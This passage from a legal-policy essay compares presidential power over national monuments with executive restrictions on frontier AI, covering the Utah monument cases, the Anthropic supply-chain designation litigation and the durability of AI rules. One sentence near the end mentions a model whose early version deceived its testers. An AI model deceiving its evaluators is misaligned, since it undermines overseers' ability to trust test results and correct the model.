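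Carson found that the President has even less discretion over the amount of land. The word "discretion" does not appear in the provision on reserving land, under which the parcels "shall be confined" to the smallest area. He wrote that the position government lawyers took at oral argument would let a President reserve all of Utah's federal land, more than 35 million acres, to protect a single miner's cabin. He called that reading unreasonable and "perhaps even absurd".

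Judge Richard Federico dissented, although he agreed that a President is not completely immune from suit. He thought Congress had left both disputed questions to the President. He wrote that cattle are easy to tell from sheep, but people on the street would disagree about whether the Grand Canyon is a landmark, a structure or an object. Deciding how much land is "compatible" with an object's care also takes judgment. He accused the majority of turning a narrow exception into ordinary review of whether the President had applied the statute correctly, which the Supreme Court had just warned against in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*.

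Federico would let courts enforce only clear limits. A judge could check whether the land was federal and whether the President had broken another statute or ignored the Act's restriction on monuments in Wyoming. Federico would have people take other complaints to Congress.

The two judges also disagreed about precedent. Carson pointed out that the Supreme Court had examined whether the Grand Canyon and the pool at Devil's Hole qualified as objects. Federico replied that the government had brought those cases, so nobody had needed to overcome sovereign immunity. That is a fair point about who can sue, but it does not explain why the Justices discussed the canyon's geology if courts could not review the President's decision. Carson has the better argument about objects, but Federico's is stronger on acreage, because how much land an object needs depends on how officials plan to care for it.

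The majority left most of the dispute undecided and sent it back to the trial judge. The open questions are whether any of Biden's objects fell outside the Act, whether he reserved too much land, whether Utah even made a plausible claim, and whether the strict test from the nuclear case applies. The judge must also reconsider claims against the agencies' interim management plans, which final plans replaced in January 2025. The individuals and the off-road group are out of the case because they did not argue in their opening brief that they had a right to sue.

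The majority also left open what a court could do if Utah won. Neither the Supreme Court nor the Tenth Circuit has found that a court may issue an injunction against a President for violating a statute, so any order might have to bind the agencies instead.

On remand, the government might not defend the monuments. *Tenth Circuit Sends Monuments Case Back to District Court*, an analysis from Harvard's environmental law program, notes that Trump himself shrank both monuments and that his administration has stopped defending several of his predecessor's actions. Four tribes and several environmental groups have joined the case and could defend them.

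Carson's reasoning would help an AI company argue that a halt to training is not "allocation" under the Defense Production Act, just as sheep are not cattle. The President would keep wide discretion to decide what national defense requires, but a court would decide what "allocation" covers, as the Supreme Court did with "regulate" in the tariff case.

### A presidential order and a Commerce Department rule

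A President who restricts AI by order needs officials to inspect data centers, issue licenses and punish violations, and a company can sue those officials. The steel companies in *Youngstown* sued Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer, not President Truman. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), business groups sued the Labor Secretary over President Clinton's order barring federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The D.C. Circuit held the order unlawful because it conflicted with federal labor law.

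An order that the President signs personally still avoids two kinds of review that an agency's decision faces under the APA. A judge can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored important evidence or gave no sensible reason, and can also set it aside if the agency skipped a required procedure.

The table compares an order signed by the President with two ways in which the Commerce Department might act.

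| Step | President's order | Commerce rule under the Defense Production Act | Commerce rule or letter under the Export Control Reform Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before it takes effect** | The APA requires no public comment or written record | Usually 30 days of public comment | No public comment required |
| **Whom the company sues** | The officials who enforce it | The department | The department |
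| **Can a judge review the evidence and reasons under the APA?** | No | Yes | No |
| **Other claims** | Ultra vires and constitutional claims | The APA also covers claims that the rule exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution | Ultra vires and constitutional claims |
| **If the company wins** | An order against the officials | The judge can cancel the rule | An order against the officials |

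The government could try to extend the President's exemption from APA review to a Defense Production Act rule. The Act gives its main powers to the President, who has delegated many of them to Commerce and other departments. Some federal trial judges have held that an agency using the President's delegated power shares the exemption, while others have disagreed. The government could also have Commerce only recommend a restriction and leave the final decision to the President, as in *Franklin*. But a company could still challenge later steps officials took to enforce the restriction.

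Export controls get more protection from judicial review, because their exemption from APA review applies whether or not the President signs them. The strict ultra vires test is also more likely to apply to them. As Carson explained, the Supreme Court developed that test to stop plaintiffs from getting around laws that limit judicial review, and the export statute is one of those laws.

That could matter in the customer's lawsuit over the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic. Under ordinary review, the department's earlier advice to cloud companies would count heavily against treating remote access as an export. Under the strict test, the customer might have to show that the department violated a specific statutory prohibition, and the advice is not one. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for export controls, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

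### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Courts have already reviewed in detail the supply-chain designation that the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the company's restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

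The department relied on two procurement statutes:

- **Section 3252 of Title 10** covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Anthropic challenged this designation under the APA and the Constitution in a federal trial court in California.
- **Section 4713 of Title 41**, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Challenges under this law go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

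Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. It argued that the government was punishing it for its views, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had neither the evidence nor the legal authority for the designations. The government said it could not trust a supplier that might interfere with lawful military operations. Its lawyers also told the California court that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to check like physical hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

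On August 27, Judge Rita Lin, who had temporarily blocked the measures in March, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows how closely a judge can examine an agency's reasons. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The memo relied heavily on the idea that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after the military installed it. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

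The department's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin contrasted this claim with how officials had behaved. Days before designating Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would treat the company as essential to national security. Right after the designation, the department was still negotiating a contract and told the company "we are very close here".

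Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She also held that the designation did not meet the definition in Section 3252 and was arbitrary and capricious. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the government had acted ultra vires. A company challenging an order that only the President had signed could not bring the APA claims that succeeded here, but it could still bring the two constitutional claims.

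On September 25, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the second designation, ruling 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. In April, the court had refused to suspend that designation, citing "an active military conflict" and the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the September ruling that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work. The majority attributed the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to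 Agree* (2026).

The statutes' wording explains part of the split, because an American supplier in a contract dispute fits "any person" much more easily than "adversary". The law professor Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The objection has some force, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, and openly refusing a contract term is a very different kind of act.

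The judges also disagreed about how much to trust the government's account. Lin accepted that officials deserve deference on national security but found that their own words and conduct contradicted their stated fear. The D.C. Circuit majority thought weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Thayer (2026), a prominent supporter of the designation, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin was right not to let the phrase "national security" end judicial review. But Thayer, writing for the pro-Trump think tank America First Policy Institute, also argued that Lin had discounted what the military needs from a critical supplier.

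For now, the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The case was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government had already appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, according to Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief (2026).

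The D.C. Circuit's decision gives some support to a President who wants to restrict frontier AI, because two judges accepted a prediction about what a company might do to its model. But they were reviewing the military's choice of what to use in its own systems, and even Lin said the department was free to choose its AI supplier. A halt to private training would not involve such a choice, so the government would have a weaker claim to the same deference.

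### How long a lawsuit takes

A short restriction may end before any court decides whether it was lawful. The department made its determination under Section 4713 on March 3, 2026. If a 90-day halt to a training run had begun that day, it would have ended on June 1, almost four months before the D.C. Circuit ruled, even though the court had expedited the case. Lawsuits over monuments can take much longer. Biden enlarged the Utah monuments in October 2021, and by the time of the Tenth Circuit's decision in June 2026, no court had ruled on whether he had exceeded his authority under the Act.

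In a challenge to a 90-day halt, the most important ruling would be the first one, on whether to suspend the halt while the case continues. Anthropic won this kind of temporary relief in California 17 days after it sued, but the D.C. Circuit denied it similar relief two weeks later. The California judge thought the company would probably win, while the D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the needs of a military at war. A developer facing a halt could point to the value it would lose in three months, and the government would answer that a dangerous model could do far more harm than a delay.

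## Whether a later President can undo the restriction

The fifth premise is that a restriction on frontier AI will last long enough to matter. Even if the courts uphold a restriction, the next President can end it on the day he or she takes office. Most national monuments have kept their protection under Presidents of both parties, which seems to support the premise. But some Presidents have cut monuments sharply, and the Justice Department now maintains that a President may abolish one altogether. AI restrictions are even easier to undo, because the laws that authorize them leave little doubt that the executive can lift them.

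### Castle Pinckney

In 1924 President Coolidge made Castle Pinckney, a small fort in the harbor of Charleston, South Carolina, a national monument. In 1938 Attorney General Homer Cummings considered a proposal to abolish the monument and advised that the President had no power to do so.

Cummings reasoned that a President who reserves land under a statute carries out an instruction from Congress, so the reservation has the same force as the statute. A President who canceled it would in effect repeal an act of Congress. He relied on an 1862 opinion about a military reservation at Rock Island, Illinois, in which an earlier Attorney General compared the President to a trustee, who may carry out a trust but not undo it afterward. But Cummings accepted that Presidents could remove land from a monument under the smallest-area requirement, as several had done.

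His opinion stood for 87 years. According to the Congressional Research Service, when tribes and environmental groups sued over President Trump's 2017 cuts to two Utah monuments, government lawyers defended the cuts but conceded that a President could not abolish a monument.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on the law, disavowed Cummings's opinion on May 27, 2025. The White House had asked about Chuckwalla and Sáttítla Highlands, two California monuments that President Biden created in his last week in office. *Revocation of Prior Monument Designations* (2025), the OLC's opinion, concluded that Trump could revoke both. Courts do not have to follow that opinion. As of July 2026, no President had claimed to abolish a monument outright.

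### Does a power to declare include a power to revoke?

The Antiquities Act does not mention undoing a monument, so both sides have to argue from other evidence. OLC relies on a general rule that an official who may decide something may also reconsider it. Presidents freely revoke executive orders, and the D.C. Circuit wrote in 1950 that the power to reconsider is "inherent in the power to decide".

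Opponents answer that Congress holds the power over federal land and gave the President only the part it named. They add that some presidential acts are final, since a President cannot withdraw a pardon or take back a signature on a bill. Agencies can repeal their own rules, and the APA defines rulemaking to include repeal, but no comparable statute covers proclamations. The opponents' argument is slightly stronger, because OLC's examples mostly concern agencies or orders that Presidents give to their own staff.

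The smallest-area requirement gives OLC a second argument. Reserved land "shall be confined" to the smallest area needed to protect the objects, and OLC reads this as a continuing duty. If a President decides that nothing on the land deserves protection, the smallest area is zero. This reasoning works for trimming a boundary after a better survey but less well for abolishing a monument, because the requirement concerns the land around an object and assumes there is an object to protect. It also does not establish who may decide that an object has stopped being a monument.

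OLC's best evidence is what Presidents have done:

- In 1911 President Taft removed 25,625 acres from the 60,776-acre Petrified Forest monument in Arizona, after a geological survey.
- In 1912 he cut the Navajo monument, also in Arizona, from 160 square miles to three tracts totaling 360 acres. That was a reduction of more than 99 percent.
- In 1915 President Wilson removed 313,280 acres, almost half, from the Mount Olympus monument in Washington State to allow a railroad and logging.
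- In 1945 President Truman took 4,700 acres from the Santa Rosa Island monument in Florida because the War Department wanted the land.

Some of these cuts corrected boundaries that had been guesses. Taft reserved the Navajo land before anyone had surveyed the ruins, and his first proclamation covered only as much land as might be needed for them. Wilson's cut is harder to explain as a correction, because he wanted the timber. The Interior Department's chief lawyer advised in 1915 that a President could revoke a monument, contrary to Cummings's 1938 opinion. But OLC's last example before Trump dates from 1963, and none of the pre-Trump examples abolished a monument entirely.

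Other land laws of the period suggest that the President has no power to revoke a monument. The Pickett Act of 1910 let the President withdraw public land from sale or settlement, and the withdrawals lasted "until revoked by him or by an Act of Congress". An 1897 amendment to the forest-reserve law let Presidents shrink or cancel the reserves. Cummings inferred that Congress knew how to grant this power and did not grant it for monuments.

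Government lawyers reply that the same clause of the Pickett Act also mentions revocation by Congress, a power nobody doubted Congress had. The clause may therefore describe powers that both branches already had. OLC also points out that Cummings's inference is too broad. The 1897 amendment expressly allowed both reductions and cancellations, so if silence in the Antiquities Act rules out cancellations, it should rule out reductions too.

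The 1897 debate weakens OLC's case more than OLC acknowledges. A congressman from South Dakota said that the President had always had power to modify a forest reserve. John Lacey, who would later sponsor the Antiquities Act, disagreed, saying the President had "no power to restrict it or annul it". Congress then expressly gave the President that power in the forest law, but Lacey's own bill left it out nine years later. OLC cites the exchange only to show that the question was unsettled, but it also shows that the sponsor of the 1906 law thought an express grant was necessary.

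The dispute is more even over a clause in the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 that bars the Secretary of the Interior from modifying or revoking national monuments. According to the House committee's report, the bill would "specifically reserve to the Congress" that authority, which suggests that nobody in the executive branch has it. But the clause mentions only the Secretary. It also has a sensible purpose on OLC's reading, because the same act gave the Secretary a broad new power to revoke other withdrawals. The enacted text counts for more than the committee's report, so the clause does little to limit the President.

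Cummings was inconsistent in accepting a power to reduce monuments, which the Act does not mention, while rejecting a power to abolish them partly because the Act does not mention it. Critics who deny both powers are more consistent, but they have to treat half a century of reductions as unlawful. OLC avoids both problems by accepting both powers, but under its reading a law for protecting antiquities protects them only as long as Presidents want it to. On the whole, the evidence supports a power to correct boundaries better than a power to abolish monuments. The dispute in Utah is over where correction ends and abolition begins.

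### Two monuments in Utah

Presidents have redrawn two neighboring monuments in southern Utah three times in nine years.

| Date | President | Bears Ears | Grand Staircase-Escalante |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 18, 1996 | Clinton | Not yet a monument | Created, about 1.7 million acres |
| December 28, 2016 | Obama | Created, about 1.35 million acres | Not changed |
| December 4, 2017 | Trump | Cut to about 0.2 million acres | Cut from 1.87 to about 1 million acres |
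| October 8, 2021 | Biden | Restored, about 1.36 million acres | Restored, about 1.87 million acres |
| July 13, 2026 | Trump | Cut to 121,096 acres | Cut to 181,541 acres |

The 2026 proclamations removed about 91 percent of Bears Ears and 90 percent of Grand Staircase-Escalante. People disagree about what to call this. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and ABC News' *Trump reduces size of 2 national monuments in Utah* (2026) both describe the proclamations as reducing the monuments. A lawyer for five tribes that have sued says that Trump is trying to revoke the monuments, according to Abourezk's *Tribes sue Trump administration over efforts to shrink Utah national monuments* (2026).

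Both of Trump's proclamations are reductions in form. The White House's *Modifying the Bears Ears National Monument* (2026) declares the boundaries "hereby modified" and keeps two units under the old name. One unit includes the twin buttes that gave the monument its name and five separate parcels, including 88 acres around the Citadel cliff dwelling and 693 acres around the site of an oil well drilled in 1926. The White House's *Modifying the Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument* (2026) also keeps two units, one of them 8,900 acres around a dinosaur bonebed.

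Trump's reasons went beyond correcting a boundary. He found that many things Biden listed, such as "deep sandstone canyons", were generic scenery and had never qualified as objects, and that others, such as rock carvings and stone tools, were too common in the region to count. He added that other laws already protected much of the land, that the agencies lacked the money to manage such a large area, and that the country needed the region's uranium and copper.

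OLC's own definition helps the tribes. OLC maintains that a monument is the protected object, not the land around it. If OLC is right, a President who finds that hundreds of objects never deserved protection has revoked hundreds of monuments, even though a place called Bears Ears is still on the map. If the monument is the place, Trump has made it much smaller. The 2026 proclamations are therefore reductions in form, but "revocation" fairly describes their effect on most of the objects.

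The proclamations also weaken the idea that the smallest area is a fact that a President discovers. Biden's smallest area for Bears Ears was eleven times the size of Trump's in 2026, which excluded land that Trump had kept in 2017.

No court has decided whether the cuts were lawful. The Hopi and other tribes filed *Hopi Tribe v. Trump* on December 4, 2017, the day of the first cuts. In January 2020, the tribes and environmental groups asked for a ruling on the legal question. The judge had not ruled when Biden restored the monuments, and put the cases on hold. In September, NRDC (2026), one of the environmental groups, asked to add the second cuts to its complaint.

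*Judge reopens lawsuits challenging cuts of Bears Ears, Grand Staircase-Escalante* (Knox, 2026) reports that Tanya Chutkan, a federal judge in Washington, let the old cases resume on October 13. Chutkan also ordered the government to give 48 hours' notice before any work that disturbs the ground on the excluded land. On November 18 the five tribes filed two more lawsuits in the same court, one for each monument. The tribes also object that Trump disbanded the Bears Ears Commission, through which tribes helped manage the land.

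The Tenth Circuit's June ruling in *Garfield County v. Trump* could help them. If judges may ask whether Biden reserved too much land, they may also ask whether 121,096 acres is enough for "proper care and management" of the objects. But even a complete victory would come after most of a decade in which the monument's size depended on who was President.

### Keeping the monument and lifting the rules

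A President can also leave a monument in place but lift key restrictions within it. On April 17, 2025, Trump reopened much of the Pacific Islands Heritage marine monument to commercial fishing. On February 6, 2026, he did the same for the Northeast Canyons and Seamounts monument in the Atlantic. He had first lifted the Atlantic ban in 2020, and Biden had restored it in 2021.

Environmental groups challenged both proclamations, arguing among other things that the Antiquities Act does not let a President strip protection from a monument. The court in the Atlantic case may never decide that question. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government asked the court in July 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had not shown that the change harmed them.

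The Pacific case shows that a proclamation alone may not lift a restriction that is also written into agency regulations. About a week after Trump's proclamation, the federal fisheries agency told fishing companies by letter that they could start, but its own regulations still prohibited commercial fishing there. In August 2025 Micah Smith, a federal judge in Hawaii, ruled that the agency had to ask for public comment before setting those regulations aside. The parties later entered settlement talks, and the court paused the case in January 2026.

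An AI restriction could be treated the same way. A President could keep Executive Order 14409's category of covered frontier models but stop asking developers for early access. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's exemptions from the June 2026 license requirement for Anthropic worked similarly.

### How long AI measures have lasted

The record for AI is short, and every measure in it ended or weakened quickly.

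| Measure | Began | Ended | Time in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, with its reporting duty | October 30, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | Under 15 months | Trump revoked it on his first day back in office |
| Executive Order 14141 on leasing federal sites | January 14, 2025 | July 23, 2025 | Just over 6 months | Trump revoked it in a replacement order |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | May 13, 2025 | About 4 months | Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it |
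| License requirement for Anthropic's Mythos 5 | June 12, 2026 | Partly lifted June 26, 2026 | 2 weeks in full | Lutnick exempted trusted partners and foreign employees |

The Muir Woods and Devils Tower monuments have lasted more than a century, while no binding federal restriction on frontier AI has lasted two years. Bears Ears is an exception among monuments. Its original boundaries stood for only 341 days, less time than Executive Order 14110 was in force.

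Timing explains some of this. Biden signed Executive Order 14141 six days before he left office, and Commerce issued the Diffusion Rule in the same week. Most of the rule's requirements would have applied from May 15, 2025, and Commerce abandoned it two days earlier. A President who acted early in a term could expect a restriction to last up to four years unless the same administration changed course, which the 2026 letter shows can happen.

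The law protects AI restrictions from revocation less than it protects monuments. Cummings's argument against revocation depends on a statute that lets the President reserve land but does not mention undoing the reservation. Under the statutes available for AI, a President can end an IEEPA emergency by proclamation or let it lapse at the yearly renewal, and the Commerce Department can remove items from the export control list as well as add them. Officials can end a Defense Production Act order whenever they want, and the Act itself is temporary. Even a complete win for the tribes in Utah would not make an AI restriction harder to lift.

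### Why a final rule is harder to withdraw

A President who wants an AI restriction to outlast the administration would do better to have an agency issue it as a final rule. Repealing a rule also counts as rulemaking, so the agency usually has to publish a proposal, take comments, answer the important ones and explain the change. This often takes a year or more, and the old rule stays in force in the meantime.

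Courts enforce the duty to explain. In 1981 the Reagan administration withdrew a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set the withdrawal aside because the agency, which doubted the automatic seatbelts, had given no good reason for dropping airbags too. In 2020 the Court blocked the first Trump administration from ending a program that protected about 700,000 young immigrants from deportation. The government had the power to end the program, but the Department of Homeland Security had not considered how people had come to rely on it. An agency has to show that it knows it is changing course and has good reasons, but it need not prove that its new policy is better than the old one.

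The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110 could have had this protection. If Commerce had finalized its proposed reporting rule before Trump took office, revoking the order would not have ended the rule. Companies would have had to keep reporting until the department properly repealed it or a court struck it down.

Three things limit this advantage. Export controls are exempt from the APA, so the Commerce Department can withdraw them almost as easily as it issues them. An agency can also stop enforcing a rule long before repealing it, as Commerce did with the Diffusion Rule. And judges rarely order the government to enforce a rule against someone else.

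The third limit is that somebody has to sue. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who can show a concrete injury of their own. Tribes, hikers and scientists who use a particular canyon can often do that when a President opens it to mining. A restriction on a dangerous model protects nearly everyone to a small and uncertain degree, and courts tend to turn away plaintiffs with that kind of interest. The companies with the clearest stake in the rule would usually welcome its repeal. A hospital or power company that expected attacks from the model might sue, but it would have to persuade a judge that the attacks were likely and that repealing the rule would cause them.

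A President therefore has to choose between an order that is harder to challenge in court and a rule that is harder to remove.

### What happens during a gap

On the Utah land, a lapse in protection can do lasting harm even if a later President restores the restriction. Under federal mining law, anyone who stakes a claim on open land and discovers a valuable deposit gains a right that later monument designations normally leave in place. NRDC alleges that companies staked claims on the land excluded in 2017, and that damaging work took place there, before Biden restored Bears Ears. In its September 2026 filing, NRDC says companies had already begun staking claims again. The 2026 proclamation did not open the land to mining until September 11, 60 days after Trump signed it. It gives no rights to anyone who staked a claim earlier, but someone without a valid claim can still destroy a site with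 a bulldozer.

The damage is limited, though. Ralph Cameron lost his claim at the Grand Canyon because he had found no workable ore, and many modern claims would fail the same test. Some of the excluded land also keeps other protection, because federal law requires the government to preserve the wilderness character of about 427,000 acres of the former Bears Ears monument and more than 800,000 acres of the former Grand Staircase-Escalante monument. When Biden restored the monuments in 2021, after nearly four years, most of the land was still worth protecting. A President who restores a monument recovers the land intact, except where someone has dug it up.

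The harm from a gap in an AI restriction depends on what happens to the model. A company that offers a model over the internet can switch it off, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026. People keep what they have learned or built with the model but can no longer use it. If the company finished training a model during the gap but did not release it, officials could still order the company to keep the weights locked up, provided they had the legal power and nobody had stolen a copy.

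Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but anyone who had downloaded the files could keep running them and pass them on. If a ban on publishing weights lapsed for one day, a President who restored it could not undo what a company uploaded that day.

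Chutkan's order for the Utah land suggests a partial remedy. With 48 hours' notice, opponents of a mine can ask a judge to stop the digging before it starts. A court could in principle require similar notice before a company publishes weights, if somebody had a right to sue, but it could not undo the release afterward.

A halt can also cause irreversible losses. It delays any benefits the model would have had, such as finding a treatment, and people who needed them sooner cannot recover the lost time. A company may permanently lose its lead to a rival. These losses are usually smaller than the worst outcomes that supporters of a halt fear, but they are much more certain.

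### Is a temporary halt worth having?

The origins of the Antiquities Act offer some encouragement to supporters of a short restriction. In 1904 the archaeologist Francis Kelsey asked a Senate committee for a law that would make it possible "instantly to stop these depredations" and keep the ruins as they were until Congress had time to deal with them in detail. OLC quotes the request to show that the Act's supporters wanted speed more than permanence. The request also shows that temporary protection can be worth having. The Grand Canyon was a national monument for eleven years before Congress made it a national park in 1919, and during those years the government could resist men like Cameron.

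A temporary halt on AI can have lasting benefits, even if it does not survive the next election, when people can finish a useful task before it ends. If a new model is good at finding flaws in software, a halt of a few weeks lets software makers fix those flaws before attackers can use the model. The fixes remain after the halt ends. Outside experts can test the model in the same period, and a later President cannot erase what they learn. The developer can also use the time to protect the model's weights from theft.

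The first argument against a temporary halt is that a developer that expects it to end can keep buying chips, collecting data and planning the next run, then make up much of the lost time. Developers in other countries need not stop at all. A company also has little reason to change how it works for a rule it expects the next President to cancel. NRDC complains of "erratic ping-ponging" over Bears Ears, and repeated switches in AI policy would add the risk that a company fearing a new ban would hurry to publish a model while it still could.

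Opponents can also say that a delay helps only if the danger shrinks with time, as it does when someone fixes a software flaw. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon is about as dangerous on the ninety-first day as on the first, unless the company has found a way to remove that ability or the government has improved its defenses.

Each answer is right about a different kind of restriction. A halt of weeks or months needs little protection from reversal, and it is useful if officials can name the work to be done during it. A ban on training above a certain size has to last as long as the danger does, and an executive order cannot guarantee that. A 90-day halt to training the model whose early version deceived its testers falls in between. The investigators might find and correct the cause within 90 days. If they did not, the President would have to extend the halt on the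 same weak legal authority or let the company resume training a model that was no safer than before.

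## How Congress responds to unilateral action

A restriction on frontier AI would last much longer if Congress wrote it into law. The sixth premise is that Congress will at least tolerate a President's action, and may confirm it. Congress has turned many monuments into national parks, but it responded to two of the most disputed monument decisions by taking away part of the President's power.

### Silence as permission

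In September 1909 the director of the Geological Survey warned that the government would lose its California oil land within months. An 1897 law let anyone search public land for oil without charge and buy the land for a nominal sum, and the Navy would soon have to buy back fuel that the government had practically given away. On September 27 President Taft barred new claims on public land within an area of about three million acres in California and Wyoming. He said he was acting "in aid of proposed legislation", and no statute expressly gave him the power.

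Six months later, prospectors entered a closed tract in Wyoming and struck oil. The government sued to recover the land and the value of 50,000 barrels. The dispute led to *United States v. Midwest Oil Company* (1915), the leading Supreme Court authority for the idea that Congress can grant a power by leaving a practice alone.

Justice Joseph Lamar declined to decide whether Taft could have closed the land if no earlier President had done the same. He counted at least 252 earlier orders that reserved public land without a statute, for Indian reservations, military posts and bird refuges. In 1902 the Senate had asked the Land Office what land it had withdrawn and by what authority. The office listed about 100 orders and claimed a long-recognized power, and Congress never objected. Lamar wrote that Congress's "silence was acquiescence," which he treated as consent until Congress revoked the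 power.

Congress took 61 years after *Midwest Oil* to repeal the president's implied power to withdraw public land. In 1941 Attorney General Robert Jackson, who later wrote the *Youngstown* concurrence, ruled that the power had survived a 1910 statute on land withdrawals. He too relied partly on Congress's acquiescence, according to the *History of Public Land Law Development*. The Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 repealed the implied power, citing *Midwest Oil*. It also repealed 29 withdrawal statutes, as Wheatley notes in *Withdrawals Under the Federal Land Policy Management Act of 1976*, but it left the Antiquities Act in place. The Act's survival is better evidence of consent than silence is, because Congress was reviewing the executive's land powers one by one.

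Frontier AI has no comparable practice. The executive first imposed compulsory measures in 2023, and none lasted long. Lamar's reasoning also depended on ownership. He compared the President to an agent managing an owner's land and stressed that the orders took nothing from private citizens, who had no right to public land until they made a valid claim. A halt to a training run would immediately stop a company from using its own property.

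Congress has left alone the Commerce Department's industry surveys and its export letters to chip companies. That practice could support a narrower argument, in defense of another survey or export letter. It does not help defend a halt to training, which no President has tried, and Lamar himself wrote that the executive cannot "by his course of action create a power".

### From monument to national park

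The Grand Canyon is the best example of Congress confirming what a President did. In 1882 Benjamin Harrison, then a senator from Indiana, introduced a bill to make the canyon a park. That bill and his two later attempts failed. Congress created Grand Canyon National Park in February 1919, eleven years after Roosevelt proclaimed the canyon a national monument. By then a railroad and several hotels depended on the canyon's visitors.

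Congress took much longer to turn other monuments into national parks. Arches, in Utah, became a monument in 1929 and a park in 1971. Death Valley became a monument in 1933 and a park in 1994. Congress could wait because monument status does not expire, so the land stayed protected.

An AI restriction would also have to stay in force until Congress acted. The Grand Canyon monument lasted through two changes of President before Congress acted, but no binding federal restriction on frontier AI has lasted through even one. The monument also gained supporters as tourism grew. A ban on large training runs might win support from companies that sell testing and auditing, but the developers it restricted would have a much larger financial interest in ending it.

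### Jackson Hole

Jackson Hole is the valley below the Teton Range in Wyoming. According to EBSCO's *Jackson Hole National Monument*, conservationists wanted to add it to Grand Teton National Park, which covered little more than the mountains, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. offered the government 35,000 acres in the valley. Congress refused to make the valley a park. On March 15, 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt made 221,610 acres of it a national monument instead.

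Congress passed a bill to abolish the monument, and Roosevelt vetoed it, as *Time* reported. A House committee had warned that the monument would shrink the local tax base and destroy the cattle business. Its Senate counterpart concluded that Roosevelt had exceeded his authority under the Antiquities Act and set "a dangerous precedent", according to the Congressional Research Service.

Wyoming also went to court. In *State of Wyoming v. Franke* (1945), Judge T. Blake Kennedy accepted that the monument would do the state "great hardship and a substantial amount of injustice". But he declined to interfere, writing that "the burden is on the Congress" to pass a remedy. He also noted that Congress had provided no money to run the monument, so the Interior Department had partly suspended its management.

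After Interior officials negotiated a compromise with Wyoming (National Parks Traveler, 2016), President Truman signed a law on September 14, 1950, that merged Jackson Hole National Monument into an enlarged Grand Teton National Park. The law kept the valley protected, as Roosevelt's supporters wanted, but it also amended the Antiquities Act to end later Presidents' power to proclaim monuments anywhere in Wyoming.

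Roosevelt's veto mattered because his opponents had a majority in Congress but not the two-thirds they needed to override him. A President who restricted AI could likewise veto a bill to undo the restriction. But a veto would not help when opponents only need Congress not to act. Congress denied the monument funding by not appropriating any. Similarly, opponents of a restriction based on the Defense Production Act's temporary powers would only have to block the next extension.

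Because bills are hard to pass, congressional inaction does not show that most members approve of how Presidents use the Antiquities Act. Members have introduced many bills to curb the Act. One in the current Congress would end each new monument within six months by default and bar Presidents from designating the same land again for 25 years. None of these bills has passed, but that may only show that critics lack the votes to change the law.

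### Alaska

In 1971 Congress let the Interior Secretary close up to 80 million acres of federal land in Alaska while Congress decided which areas to protect permanently. The closures would expire in December 1978. Leshy (2025), a teaching text on Alaska's public lands, recounts that the House passed a strong protection bill in the spring of 1978, but a Senate committee produced a much weaker one. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska then threatened to block a vote by prolonging debate (a filibuster), which ended hopes of a compromise or an extension of the closures.

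The Carter administration planned to use a different power to keep the land closed. Before it could, Alaska filed claims to land that the bills would have turned into parks. On December 1, 1978, Carter created or enlarged 17 monuments covering about 56 million acres. His Interior Secretary soon closed about 40 million more acres.

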